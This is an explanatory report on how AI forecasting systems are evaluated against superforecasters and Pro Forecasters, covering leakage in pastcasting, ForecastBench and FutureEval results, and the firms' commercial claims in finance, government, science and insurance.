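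One full test costs about $2,000, according to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). Every system answers the same questions from the same pages, so small differences between systems can be detected. With 1,810 shared questions, FutureSearch could measure a lead of 0.010 in Brier score to within about 0.003. The 50 or 60 questions in a Metaculus Cup would be far too few to detect a lead that small.

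### How leakage enters, and how to measure it

Pastcasting fails if the system can find out what happened from search results or the model's memory, because a weak forecaster can then look excellent.

Many researchers have relied on search engines' date filters to keep later information out. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They searched Google for pages from before each question opened and had a language model rate each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (gives the answer away). For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer.

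The later information got in by several routes:

- A missile database that first appeared in 2017 listed launches up to 2023, because its owners had kept updating it.
- A 2016 article had a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- A page with a 2020 date stamp mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which was enough to answer whether there would be one by 2024.

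El Lahib's team then had a model forecast 93 questions whose answers the search had revealed. The model scored 0.108 when given the pages that contained strong clues or the answer, and 0.242 when given clean pages (lower is better). The second score is barely better than answering 50% every time, so nearly all of the model's apparent skill on these questions came from leakage. These were the worst-affected questions, so the average effect would be smaller.

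Memory is harder to control, because you can't remove what a model already knows. The makers of FiveThirtyNine reported in 2024 that it was slightly more accurate than Metaculus forecasters on questions from after its model's stated cutoff of October 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), critics found that the model knew about an earthquake in November 2023, and it did substantially worse than the Metaculus average on a later set of questions. Telling a model to ignore what it knows from after a cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because models often used that knowledge anyway in Liu, Wei and colleagues' *ExAnte* (2026).

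One way to detect memorized outcomes is to stop the model from searching and compare its accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff. *WorldReasoner (2026)* found a drop after the cutoff, which suggests that the model had memorized some answers. FutureSearch ran several checks on Claude Opus 5, whose training data extend into May 2026, when some of the firm's questions were being asked. The model failed all five questions about major events that month, such as who won Eurovision. Its advantage over other models was no larger on questions close to its cutoff than on other questions. These checks are sensible, but FutureSearch concedes that more recent background knowledge may still have helped the model search.

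In November 2026 Epochal, a startup founded by three cofounders of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, launched a web archive for this kind of work. Its Time Portal lets AI agents browse the web as it was on a chosen date. The company says the archive holds over a trillion pages from the past 30 years (Faisal, 2026, *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million*). Epochal also claims it can set the cutoff to the minute and strictly block anything later (林, 2026, *前xAI創始成員成立新創 推「時光入口」助AI模擬歷史預測未來*). An audit like El Lahib's would be a good way to test that claim.

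Even a perfect archive would only stop leakage through search. A screenshot in Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l'IA prédictive* (2026) shows the Time Portal set to 31 December 1995, with a question about whether a computer could beat a chess champion. Any current model's training data would include the fact that IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Today's models can be tested fairly only on the months since their training cutoffs. Using the other 29 years or so would require a model trained only on text older than the questions.

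### How far ahead specialised systems are

The estimates of how much a specialised system adds were made at different times, and some are measured in months of progress and others in Brier points.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | *AI forecasting in 2026* | Top five bots against a plain version of the model in a live tournament | About 9 months |
| April 2026 | Liptay and colleagues | FutureSearch against Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.011 |
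| July 2026 | Alexander | Specialised systems against standard AI models | 9–12 months |
| Mid-2026 | FutureSearch | FutureSearch against Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.010 |
| June–August 2026 | FutureSearch | FutureSearch against Claude Opus 5 | 0.005 |

The nine-month figure is a rough conversion from points to months. The top five bots beat the plain version by 5 to 11 points per question, and plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the bots' lead equalled about 6 to 12 months of improvement.

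FutureSearch's own figures may overstate its system's lead in one way and understate it in another. The firm develops the system on the same kind of questions it uses for the comparison, so it may have tuned the system to the test. But the system came second in Metaculus's summer tournament for bots, 20 points behind the winner's score of about 5,800, which suggests that most of the skill is real. The rival models ran inside FutureSearch's own research program, which is already a scaffold, so the lead over a model with no scaffold would be larger.

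FutureSearch's lead of 0.010 was over Claude Opus 4.8 rather than the best model then available, because FutureSearch left out the newest models at their most expensive settings. A larger comparison, run between June and August 2026, includes Claude Opus 5 and shows a lead of only 0.005. Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 0.011, more than twice FutureSearch's lead over Opus 5. FutureSearch benefits from new models too, since its system combines several runs and some of them now use Opus 5. Still, a lead of 0.005 equals the gap between a forecaster who always reports the true chance and one who is always off by seven percentage points. In April, the stronger system cost three times as much per question as a single Opus agent, $1.68 against $0.55.

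## Do the systems match superforecasters in other tests?

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as strong groups of people. In July 2026, the median forecast of a group of superforecasters ranked first overall on ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, but its lead over the best AI systems was small enough to be luck. In FutureEval, an ongoing test run by Metaculus, a team of Pro Forecasters finished the summer about a quarter of a point per question ahead of a team of bots, a lead that could also be luck. These results neither support nor rule out FutureSearch's claim that its software has surpassed human performance.

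### Earlier claims, from resolved questions

Developers have claimed human-level or superhuman forecasting since 2024, at first based on pastcasting. The Center for AI Safety's FiveThirtyNine had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the crowd of Metaculus users. But the bot's raw forecasts scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. It beat the crowd only after its developers recalibrated its forecasts with Platt scaling, which they did not apply to the crowd's forecasts.

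FiveThirtyNine's lead was also well within the likely margin of error. Judging by the precision of FutureSearch's much larger tests, that margin would be about 0.01 with 177 questions, more than five times the lead. The result did not hold up on later questions. FutureSearch published one of the most detailed critiques of these early papers.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) made a better case that a system can match superforecasters. Its system scored 0.108 on two resolved rounds of ForecastBench questions, where lower is better, while the superforecasters' median scored 0.111. The developers checked for leaked answers and found leakage in only 1.65% of search results. That low rate is reassuring, but a few leaks could still explain a lead of 0.003. If a leaked answer improves a score from 0.25 to a perfect zero, leaks on 1.2% of questions would produce the whole lead. Since a system reads many search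 results for each question, leaks in 1.65% of results could affect more than 1.65% of questions. The developers also ran a live test on 64 prediction markets in August 2025, but it included no superforecasters, and they acknowledged that it was too small to distinguish their system's performance from the market's.

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench consists only of yes-or-no questions about events that have not happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training, as the research group Epoch AI notes. "Market questions" come from four forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative). Software writes the "dataset questions" by filling in templates with figures from sources such as Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia and ACLED, a database of armed conflicts. One might ask whether a company's share price will be higher on a certain date than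 it is today.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024. Each answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, and the researchers combined the answers, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). As of July 2026, the Institute had not asked superforecasters for new forecasts, so it was comparing that year's AI systems with people who had answered different questions two years earlier.

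The Institute adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions to make the comparison possible. As a simplified example, suppose the superforecasters scored 0.08 on questions where a reference group of forecasters averaged 0.12, and a new system scores 0.10 on questions where the reference group averages 0.14. Each did 0.04 better than the reference group, so they rank as equals. This works only if the reference group is as good at the second set of questions as it was at the first. Small errors in the adjustment matter when the gap between people and AI is small.

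### The July 2026 finding

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that superforecasters were still ahead of every model. The Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in a straight line and expected AI to draw level in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, about four months before the central date, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by two from xAI and one from Google DeepMind.

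The superforecasters' median still ranked first, scoring 69.3 on the Institute's index, where higher is better. Lightning Rod, an AI forecasting company, reported that score and its own model's fourth-place score of 67.7.

For each system, the Institute calculated how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one it observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The result was 41% for Cassi (a one-sided p-value of 0.41), 16% and 15% for xAI's two systems, and 14% for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually require a figure below 5% before they call a gap real, so all four systems count as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

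"Indistinguishable" is a much weaker claim than "equal". If you toss a coin ten times and get six heads, the coin could be fair, but it could also be one that lands heads 60% of the time. Similarly, a small enough test can't distinguish any forecaster from any other. To show that two forecasters are about equal, you would have to decide in advance how large a gap matters, then collect enough questions to rule out any larger gap. Google DeepMind's 14% is mild evidence that the superforecasters are better, while Cassi's 41% is close to what you would expect if it and the superforecasters were equal.

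The best system's rank also benefits from the number of forecasters tested. ForecastBench had tested 527 by 11 August 2026, according to Dominus (2026). If dozens of them were slightly worse than the superforecasters, one or two would probably score as well by chance. But luck doesn't explain the results on dataset questions, where 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, up from one in May.

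It isn't surprising that people lose on those questions, which mostly require looking up figures and calculating how often they rise or fall. The market questions are a better test of judgement, and Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on them. Earlier in the year, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, had said they were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on market questions. Forecasters receive the current market price with each question and can stay close to it, so the new ranking isn't proof of independent judgement.

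In November Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans, citing ForecastBench. But the Institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

### The superforecasters' objections

Good Judgment objected within weeks. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its arguments are sound. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the people in the 2024 test worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions as a team and revise their forecasts as news comes in, and experiments in the original Good Judgment Project showed that teams consistently beat individuals. The 2024 group also lacked the AI research tools that skilled forecasters now use.

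One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) raised the opposite complaint, that the test compares a single model with a crowd's median forecast. Taking the median gives the people some of the benefit of teamwork without any discussion. The complaint has less force now that the leading systems also combine several models. ForecastBench can't measure how much the superforecasters would have gained from discussion.

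The company is also unimpressed by the questions. The Institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A sports database or a climate record would help a lot in answering either, so they are not much different from dataset questions. *AIA Forecaster* makes a similar criticism of several live tests, noting that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings and Metaculus's bot tournament includes questions about podcast rankings. Such questions are fine for measuring calibration, but few clients would pay for the answers.

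Superforecasters had expected roughly this outcome, and sooner than the other groups surveyed. In a survey that the Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* emphasizes that many superforecasters also thought beating the baseline wouldn't mean much, because the baseline was old and the questions were data-heavy. That summary of their doubts is fair, and they stated them before the result came in.

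The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. This would replace the old baseline, but the superforecasters would still lack teamwork unless the Institute also has them work together.

### FutureEval

Metaculus meets both objections in FutureEval by recruiting people anew each season and letting them confer. In the spring 2026 season, ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 questions that were also put to the bots. The Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of those three days, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them to prevent copying.

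Metaculus ranked all 173 bots in the tournament on about 200 other questions and picked the top ten for the opposing team. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would have favoured bots that had been lucky on those questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts.

Metaculus then compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever actually happened:

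Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the Pros give it 80%. If the event happens, the bots score −13. If it doesn't, they score +41, because they gave that outcome 30% and the Pros gave it only 20%. An average of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
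|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Metaculus lists no comparison with Pros for autumn 2025. The last interval is an estimate from the published p-value.

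For the first four seasons, the bots made no clear progress against the Pros. They would score −20 by giving 57% to outcomes that the Pros gave 70%. By spring 2026, nearly all of that gap had disappeared. The teams also agreed much more by then. The gap between their scores typically varied from question to question by about 42 points in spring 2025 and by 18 a year later.

In July 2026, after the spring questions had closed, Good Judgment was still citing Metaculus's earlier statement that Pros had won every season "by a large margin". Metaculus published its analysis of those questions, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), only on 2 September.

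In the summer the Pros won by 0.26 points per question, roughly the difference between giving the right outcome a 70% chance and a 70.2% chance. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart, in either direction, 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The spring p-value of 0.247 is much lower partly because Metaculus tested only whether the Pros were better. A two-sided test like the summer one would have given about 0.49.

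The summer gap is closer to zero than the spring one, but less certain. A p-value of 0.935 with a gap of 0.26 implies a margin of error of about six points either way, compared with less than four in the spring. The Pros could be better by the equivalent of giving the correct outcome a 75% chance when the bots give it 70%, or the bots could be better by nearly as much. Even if scores varied as little as they did in the spring, Metaculus would need about 800 shared questions, or eight seasons' worth, to reduce the margin of error to 1.25 points.

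In the spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions but barely won, because the bots' wins were often larger. This could happen if the Pros were more confident. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one side forecasts 70% while the other forecasts 75%. The overconfident side wins 70% of the questions by 7 points each, but loses the other 30% by 18 points each and ends up slightly behind. So counting wins would be a poor way to choose a forecaster.

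Most bots are still far behind the Pros. The median forecast of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against them, about as badly as the best ten bots had done in 2024. In the spring, the top bot scored −4.5 alone and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but scores got steadily worse as teams grew larger, levelling off at about 50 members. Combining forecasts helps only if most of them are decent, because a weak bot adds more error than it cancels.

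FutureSearch came 41st in the spring bot tournament because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Its average score per question would have put it in the top five. That is consistent with its second place in the summer, but luck matters a lot over so few questions. Hobbyists built seven of the spring's ten best bots, including two of the top three.

### Why the tests have different leaders

A bot won the summer Metaculus Cup, superforecasters led ForecastBench, and Pros led FutureEval. These results are compatible because the contests differ in almost every respect.

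| | Metaculus Cup | ForecastBench | FutureEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human side | Anyone who enters | Superforecasters in July 2024 | Ten Pro Forecasters |
| AI side | Individual bots | Individual systems | Ten best bots |
| What counts | Highest total | Group median against each system | Team against team |
| Questions | About 60 | Yes-or-no only, half from datasets | 99 in spring 2026, of several types |
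| Time allowed | Whole season, with updates | People hardly updated | Pros three days, bots 90 minutes |
| Leader, summer 2026 | A bot | Superforecasters, narrowly | Pros, narrowly |

The Cup ranks individuals, while the other two contests take the median of a group of people. A median depends less on luck, but it doesn't measure any one person's accuracy. The two methods can give different impressions of the same forecasts. In the summer the two FutureEval teams were almost level, but when Metaculus ranked everyone individually, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. In the spring nine of the ten Pros had beaten every bot.

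Taking the median helped the Pros less than the bots, probably because the Pros had already shared their work. Each Pro could read the others' forecasts before settling on a number, so each forecast already contained some of the team's knowledge, while the bots worked separately. An individual ranking therefore overstates how good the Pros are as individuals, and the team result is the fairer comparison of what ten people and ten bots can produce.

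The human groups differ in skill and in how much practice they have had. Metaculus chooses its Pros for their records on its own site, so they know its question formats and scoring well. The superforecasters on ForecastBench earned their title elsewhere and answered each question once. None of these contests compares superforecasters with Pros, so a bot that matches one group may still be behind the other.

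The mix of question types could also decide a close contest. In the spring FutureEval, the bots beat the Pros by 3.5 points on questions that asked for a number, such as the average US petrol price in April. They lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice. If half the questions had asked for a number, those averages would have given the bots a narrow overall win. Metaculus warns that the samples are small, and a year earlier the bots did worse than the Pros on all three types.

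The Cup rewards constant updating, which suits software. FutureEval removes that advantage by scoring only the forecasts standing when a question closes. It gives the Pros three days and the software 90 minutes, but de Neufville says a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. FutureEval is the most informative of the three contests about whether software has better judgement, because the people in it are current, organised and free from copying, though it needs many more questions.

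### What remains untested

Alexander thinks the main open problem is how much less successful the systems are on other kinds of question. His first example is conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Contest questions are mostly plain ones about the near future, and strong results on them don't guarantee strong results on other kinds.

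There is little evidence yet on how the systems perform on questions with horizons of more than a year. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved within about five months, and Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards short periods, with the longer-range ones still pending. Nobody can score a ten-year forecast for ten years, and by then the system that made it will be long obsolete. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions of a year or less, so there isn't a well-established human standard for longer horizons either. A client with a question about 2040 has to decide whether skill over three months is any evidence of skill over 14 years.

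Forecasts of rare events are difficult to test even over short periods. Suppose one system gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. If the second system is right, there is still a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, and the first system will look slightly better. The Brier score also hardly penalizes the mistake. Forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 1% adds 0.00008 to the expected score, about a sixtieth of FutureSearch's lead over Claude Opus 5. A logarithmic score penalizes it more, but only after a disaster has happened. A system could therefore rank first on ForecastBench and be wrong by a factor of ten about the risks that a government or an insurer cares about most.

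The third gap concerns questions with little written about them. De Neufville used to think that AI's weaker judgement would hold it back, but now believes judgement matters less, because software can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. That advantage should shrink where there are no records to analyse, such as when a company asks whether a private supplier will miss a deadline. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". People also have only the past to learn from, but they can call someone who knows the supplier. Good Judgment says AI models have not matched its superforecasters in its client work, but it describes the sample as small and gives no scores.

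## What do the firms sell, and what shows that it is worth buying?

The firms sell probability forecasts on questions their customers choose, and some also forecast quantities such as a company's revenue. AFP's report lists business, government, science and insurance as possible buyers. Neither Schwarz nor Alexander reports a measured benefit to a customer in any of these groups. The firms' best evidence of value comes from financial markets, where anyone can compare a forecast with a price.

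### Products, prices and funding

In July 2026, FutureSearch was the only AI superforecaster Alexander knew of that was open to the public. New users get $20 of free credit, enough for about four questions. Schwarz told interviewers that a forecast costs a dollar or two to make, though Alexander's question about colds used $8 of credit.

Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks to study whether the colds project will succeed, and would charge tens of thousands of dollars. In November Alexander put the usual price of such a team at thousands of dollars. For $20,000, a customer could buy 2,500 forecasts at $8 each, and Alexander's took five minutes. The superforecasters' price also covers long discussions with the client about what the question means, work that FutureSearch's customers largely have to do themselves.

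Whether a human team is worth the money depends on the stakes. If a wrong choice costs $1 million, a team that charges $20,000 per decision pays for itself only if it prevents at least one more wrong choice in every 50 decisions than the software would. Wilson reports that the Pros led the bots only narrowly last summer. That lead could easily be luck, so the test results give little reason to expect a team to do that much better on short-range questions. But the Pros competed against the combined forecast of the ten best bots, which no single firm sells.

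Low prices matter most to customers with many small questions. No company would pay superforecasters to forecast every week whether each of its 100 suppliers will deliver on time, but at $2 a forecast, a manufacturer could buy those forecasts for about $10,400 a year.

Mantic is betting on this kind of volume. In Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026), Mantic describes making 100,000 forecasts about the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. It forecast each company's 2027 revenue and earnings per share under 50 geopolitical and economic scenarios, once assuming the scenario happens and once assuming it doesn't (500 × 2 × 50 × 2). Mantic says the agent that made the forecasts is roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting and costs one-fifteenth as much per forecast.

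That comparison rests on 200 questions, some of them from Mantic's own platform. Thinking Machines published it and also supplies the service Mantic used to train the agent. In the same post, Mantic advertises that two AI systems, including its own, beat all of the more than 600 people in the summer Metaculus Cup.

Mantic raised $4 million before its launch in August 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). Episode 1, a London venture capital firm, led the round, and the trading firm DRW took part. Eclibra's AI-written article reports that Mantic raised another $25 million in September 2026 in a round led by Radical Ventures. It lists DRW, Microsoft's venture fund and Thinking Machines among the other investors. If that list is right, Thinking Machines has a financial interest in Mantic's results as well as a service to promote.

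Epochal, which built the Time Portal archive, launched with $100 million, according to Faisal. Schwarz calls FutureSearch a seed-stage startup but didn't tell his interviewers how much it had raised, and Alexander gives no figure for Preseen. Funding reflects what investors hope the firms will earn, so it is weak evidence that customers have gained anything yet.

The specialised firms also have to stay ahead of the chatbots their customers already pay for. By November Alexander thought ordinary models were only about six months behind the specialists, a smaller gap than he had estimated in July. He expects the large AI companies to copy the startups' methods. A customer who can wait half a year may get similar forecasts with an ordinary subscription.

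### Business

A manufacturer might ask whether the United States will raise its tariff on imported steel before 1 March. Suppose a higher tariff would add $1 million to the cost of the steel the manufacturer needs this year. Buying the steel now avoids that risk but costs $200,000 in storage and interest. Buying now is better if the chance of a higher tariff is above 20%, because 20% of $1 million is $200,000.

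If the manufacturer thinks the chance is 12% and a better forecast puts it at 30%, the forecast changes the decision and saves $100,000 on average. Correcting 30% to 60% improves accuracy more but saves nothing, since the manufacturer would have bought the steel anyway. A company therefore can't tell from a low Brier score how much money a forecast will save it.

Many business questions are about the company's own choices. Schwarz gives the example of a podcast host who wants to know how many views each of two possible guests would bring. An ordinary conditional forecast can mislead the company. If a shop usually cuts prices when business is slow, its sales will tend to be low in discount weeks, so a forecast of sales "given a discount" could make discounts look harmful. The shop needs to know what the discount itself would do. Alexander raised a similar problem in a draft of his July essay,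 and FutureSearch responded by adding forecasts of cause and effect to its product.

Nobody can fully check such a forecast, because the shop either offers the discount or doesn't, so it never sees both results. Mantic's scenario forecasts have the same limitation. Each scenario will either happen or not, so at most half of the 100,000 forecasts can be compared with an outcome. How much a scenario changes the outcome, which matters most to a company planning for it, will stay unknown.

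Finance firms are the clearest customers so far. According to Prediction Desk's *An AI just beat 99 of human traders*, Mantic works with traders in traditional financial markets on events that move prices, such as how different Japanese leaders might affect bond yields. Suppose yields will be 0.25 percentage points higher under one candidate than under her rival, and market prices imply a 30% chance that she will win when the right figure is 50%. Yields should then rise by 0.05 points on average. The trader needs good estimates of both the candidate's chance of winning and her effect on yields, and a contest like the Metaculus Cup mostly tests estimates of the chance. Prediction Desk gives no figure for what the traders have gained.

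AI companies also buy forecasts. Schwarz told The Transcript Desk that OpenAI hired human superforecasters when assessing GPT-4, and that DeepMind later did the same for Gemini. He wonders whether they would use people again. He can't say what the leading labs do with AI forecasts because he has signed confidentiality agreements with several of them, but he hinted that the real money in forecasting is at those labs.

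The labs could also use forecasting to test and train their own models. Schwarz argues that experts are running out of questions that are too hard for the best models but have checkable answers. Forecasting supplies them without limit, since you can ask a question nobody can answer today and wait for the outcome. A lab could pay for such questions even if it never based a decision on a forecast.

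Schwarz says he has benefited from having AI assess his decisions as chief executive. He has a stake in the claim and gives no measure of the benefit, such as which decisions he changed and what happened afterwards. Managers struggled to think of questions for FutureSearch's first forecaster, so the firms may find it harder to create demand than to improve accuracy.

### Government

A health department might ask whether measles cases in a county will exceed 50 by the end of March. The answer would affect how much vaccine it orders and whether it hires extra nurses. A defence ministry might ask about the risk of a military strike in a region before deciding whether to evacuate its citizens.

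Government agencies can already get some of these probabilities free. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts 2,821 prediction markets on such risks, with $3.8 billion in total trades. In one, people bet on whether the United States will have at least 10,000 measles cases in 2026. Asterisk considers risk monitoring the one area where prediction markets supply the information readers want. An AI forecaster would therefore add the most on questions that are too local to attract bettors or too secret to publish.

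Alexander hopes that defence analysts will cite AI forecasts of which fighter-jet design is more likely to find a use, but he names no agency that does this. A fighter jet takes many years to develop, so such a forecast would have to cover a much longer period than the few months over which anyone has tested these systems.

A county's measles forecast would be much easier to evaluate. A health department could get forecasts for all its districts, act on them in a randomly chosen half, and compare cases and wasted vaccine between the two halves. The trial would also show whether officials acted on the forecasts at all. Neither Alexander nor Schwarz describes such a trial.

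### Science

A drug company might ask, "Will this medicine beat a placebo in its final trial?" The answer would help it decide whether to pay for the trial. Schwarz says even modestly better predictions of drugs' effects would be worth many billions of dollars, because companies can produce more candidate drugs than they can safely test on people.

Even a modest improvement in forecasting could be valuable. Suppose a company has 40 candidate drugs, four of which would work, and can afford to test ten. If it chose at random, it would expect one success. If forecasts raised the success rate among the chosen drugs to 15%, it would expect 1.5 successes for the same money. The probabilities could all be somewhat too high, as long as they ranked the drugs well.

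But Schwarz is describing how much good forecasts of drug trials would be worth, and he doesn't claim that FutureSearch can make them. He isn't sure how a good forecaster of drug trials would work. It might read the relevant papers and judge the odds as a superforecaster does, or it might run huge numbers of protein-folding simulations. If simulations work best, skill at forecasting elections and wars may be of little use to a drug company.

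A donor could use the answer to Alexander's question about colds to decide whether to give to the research project. Schwarz's interview and Alexander's essay mention no drug company or research funder as a customer, and neither man reports that a forecast has improved the choice of research projects.

### Insurance

An insurer might ask, "Will fighting close this port for more than a week in the next 12 months?" It needs to estimate the probability to price cover or decide whether to offer any. Suppose the policy would pay $10 million if the port closed for that long. The insurer's expected loss would be $200,000 a year if the chance of a claim were 2%, and $300,000 if it were 3%. At an annual premium of $260,000, before other costs, the insurer would make an average of $60,000 a year at 2% but lose $40,000 at 3%.

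A single year can't show which estimate was right. The port has a 2% chance of closing under the lower estimate and a 3% chance under the higher one, so it will probably stay open either way. If it does, the odds shift by only about 1% in favour of the lower estimate. If it closes, they shift by a factor of 1.5 in favour of the higher one, which is still far from proof.

The insurer would need many policies to tell whether the risk is 2% or 3%. With 100 unrelated policies like this one, it would expect two claims a year at 2% and three at 3%. But even if 3% is right, it has a 42% chance of seeing two claims or fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 1,400 policies for a year, or 140 policies for ten years. Wars and storms often hit many policies at once, so it would need even more.

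An insurer also needs more precision at low probabilities than these systems may provide. If FutureSearch's lower limit of 3% applied here, the system would forecast a 2% risk as 3%, and the insurer would overestimate its expected loss by 50%. It might then lose the business to a competitor with a better estimate.

Neither Schwarz nor Alexander mentions insurance. The most convincing evidence for insurers would be a comparison over several years between an AI forecaster and an insurer's existing models on the same policies. The comparison should give results in dollars of profit or loss as well as Brier points, which barely reflect such small differences.

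### Why good forecasters may not make money trading

If a firm can forecast better than everyone else, people ask why it doesn't just trade on its forecasts. Schwarz answers that most trading profits have little to do with forecasting.

He says the AI systems that make money on Polymarket, a large prediction market, mostly do one of three other things. Some are market makers, which offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference. Others use arbitrage, buying something where it is cheap and selling it at the same time where it costs more. The rest react to news faster than other traders. He once spoke to a hedge fund that tried to trade on Bitcoin's volatility in the first 300 seconds after news such as a drone strike.

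Trading on a forecast is harder because the price already reflects other people's forecasts. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens trades at about 60 cents, and you correctly put the event's chance at 65%. Buying at that price would earn you an average of five cents per contract. But if the lowest asking price is 62 cents and the exchange charges a cent, you make only two. If the chance is 62% and you forecast it correctly, your forecast is still more accurate than the market price, but you lose an average of one cent per contract.

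A trader can also buy only a limited amount before the price moves to match their forecast. Alexander says that a skilled person may spend hours finding a mispriced market and then be able to put only a few thousand dollars into it. Software can search hundreds of markets a week, so an AI system might make far more than a human with the same accuracy. Its profits would then be evidence of how many markets it can search more than of better forecasts.

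Selective reporting makes trading claims hard to judge. Schwarz says hedge funds are so secretive that if one had found a way to make money from superforecasting, the public would probably never know. Funds that tried and failed have no reason to publicise it either. Most public trading results come from startups with something to sell, which would be unlikely to mention poor results.

### $35 into $2 million

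A founder told Alexander that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months of trading on Kalshi. Alexander identifies the company as Preseen. The money would have grown about 57,000-fold, doubling about every two weeks.

Luck alone is an unlikely explanation. If you make only fair bets and never borrow, your chance of ever multiplying your money 57,000-fold is at most one in 57,000, whatever system you use. One of Kalshi's many customers might still do this by gambling recklessly, and you would hear only about the winner. But far fewer than 57,000 people have founded AI forecasting companies, so the lucky gambler is unlikely to be one of them.

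It is harder to rule out that the profit came from something other than forecasting. Alexander believes the founder but doesn't list the trades, which would show whether the AI was predicting events or exploiting prices that were slow to update, a practice Schwarz describes. Alexander also doesn't say whether the founder added money after the first $35. If so, the growth would be much less remarkable.

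The founder doesn't expect to repeat these returns. Another seven months at the same rate would turn $2 million into more than $100 billion. When Alexander pointed this out, the founder said that Kalshi had a limited amount of easy money and his AI had already taken it. Other people with similar systems had also begun to compete for what was left. Even if his profits are real, they are therefore a poor guide to what a new customer could earn with the same forecasts.

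### FutureSearch's trades and stock rankings

FutureSearch publishes its trades on Polymarket and Kalshi, which makes its claims easier to check. Each week it chooses from the busiest and most geopolitical markets. Alexander was told that the firm had beaten both exchanges by margins similar to its 25% lead over the stock market. Schwarz was more cautious, saying that over hundreds of trades, profitability "fluctuates wildly at a low sample size".

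A few hundred trades are too few to tell skill from luck reliably. If a trader always paid 50 cents for contracts with a 55% chance of paying $1, a large advantage, the expected profit would be five cents per trade, but each trade would make or lose 50 cents. After 400 trades, the average profit would still typically differ from five cents by about 2.5 cents because of luck, so the advantage would be only just detectable. If trading costs took two of the five cents, detecting it equally well would require about 1,100 trades.

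Schwarz also suggests that a system with even one profitable trade has, in a sense, beaten the whole market. That is true of the one trade, but a single profit is almost no evidence of skill, since half of all people who bet on a coin toss make a profit. He concedes that none of his evidence is very credible on its own.

FutureSearch bases its stock-market claim on a ranking of shares that it published in August 2025, partly behind a paywall. To rank the shares, the firm forecast some basic financial figures for each company and projected them forward. About ten months later, Schwarz said that the resulting portfolio "looks extremely good", and Alexander reports a lead of 25% for what he calls a market-neutral portfolio.

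A market-neutral portfolio holds shares the investor expects to do well and bets against an equal value of shares she expects to do badly. If the first group rises by 20% and the second by 5%, she makes 15% before costs. A rise or fall in the market affects both groups and largely cancels out, so the result depends on how well she chose.

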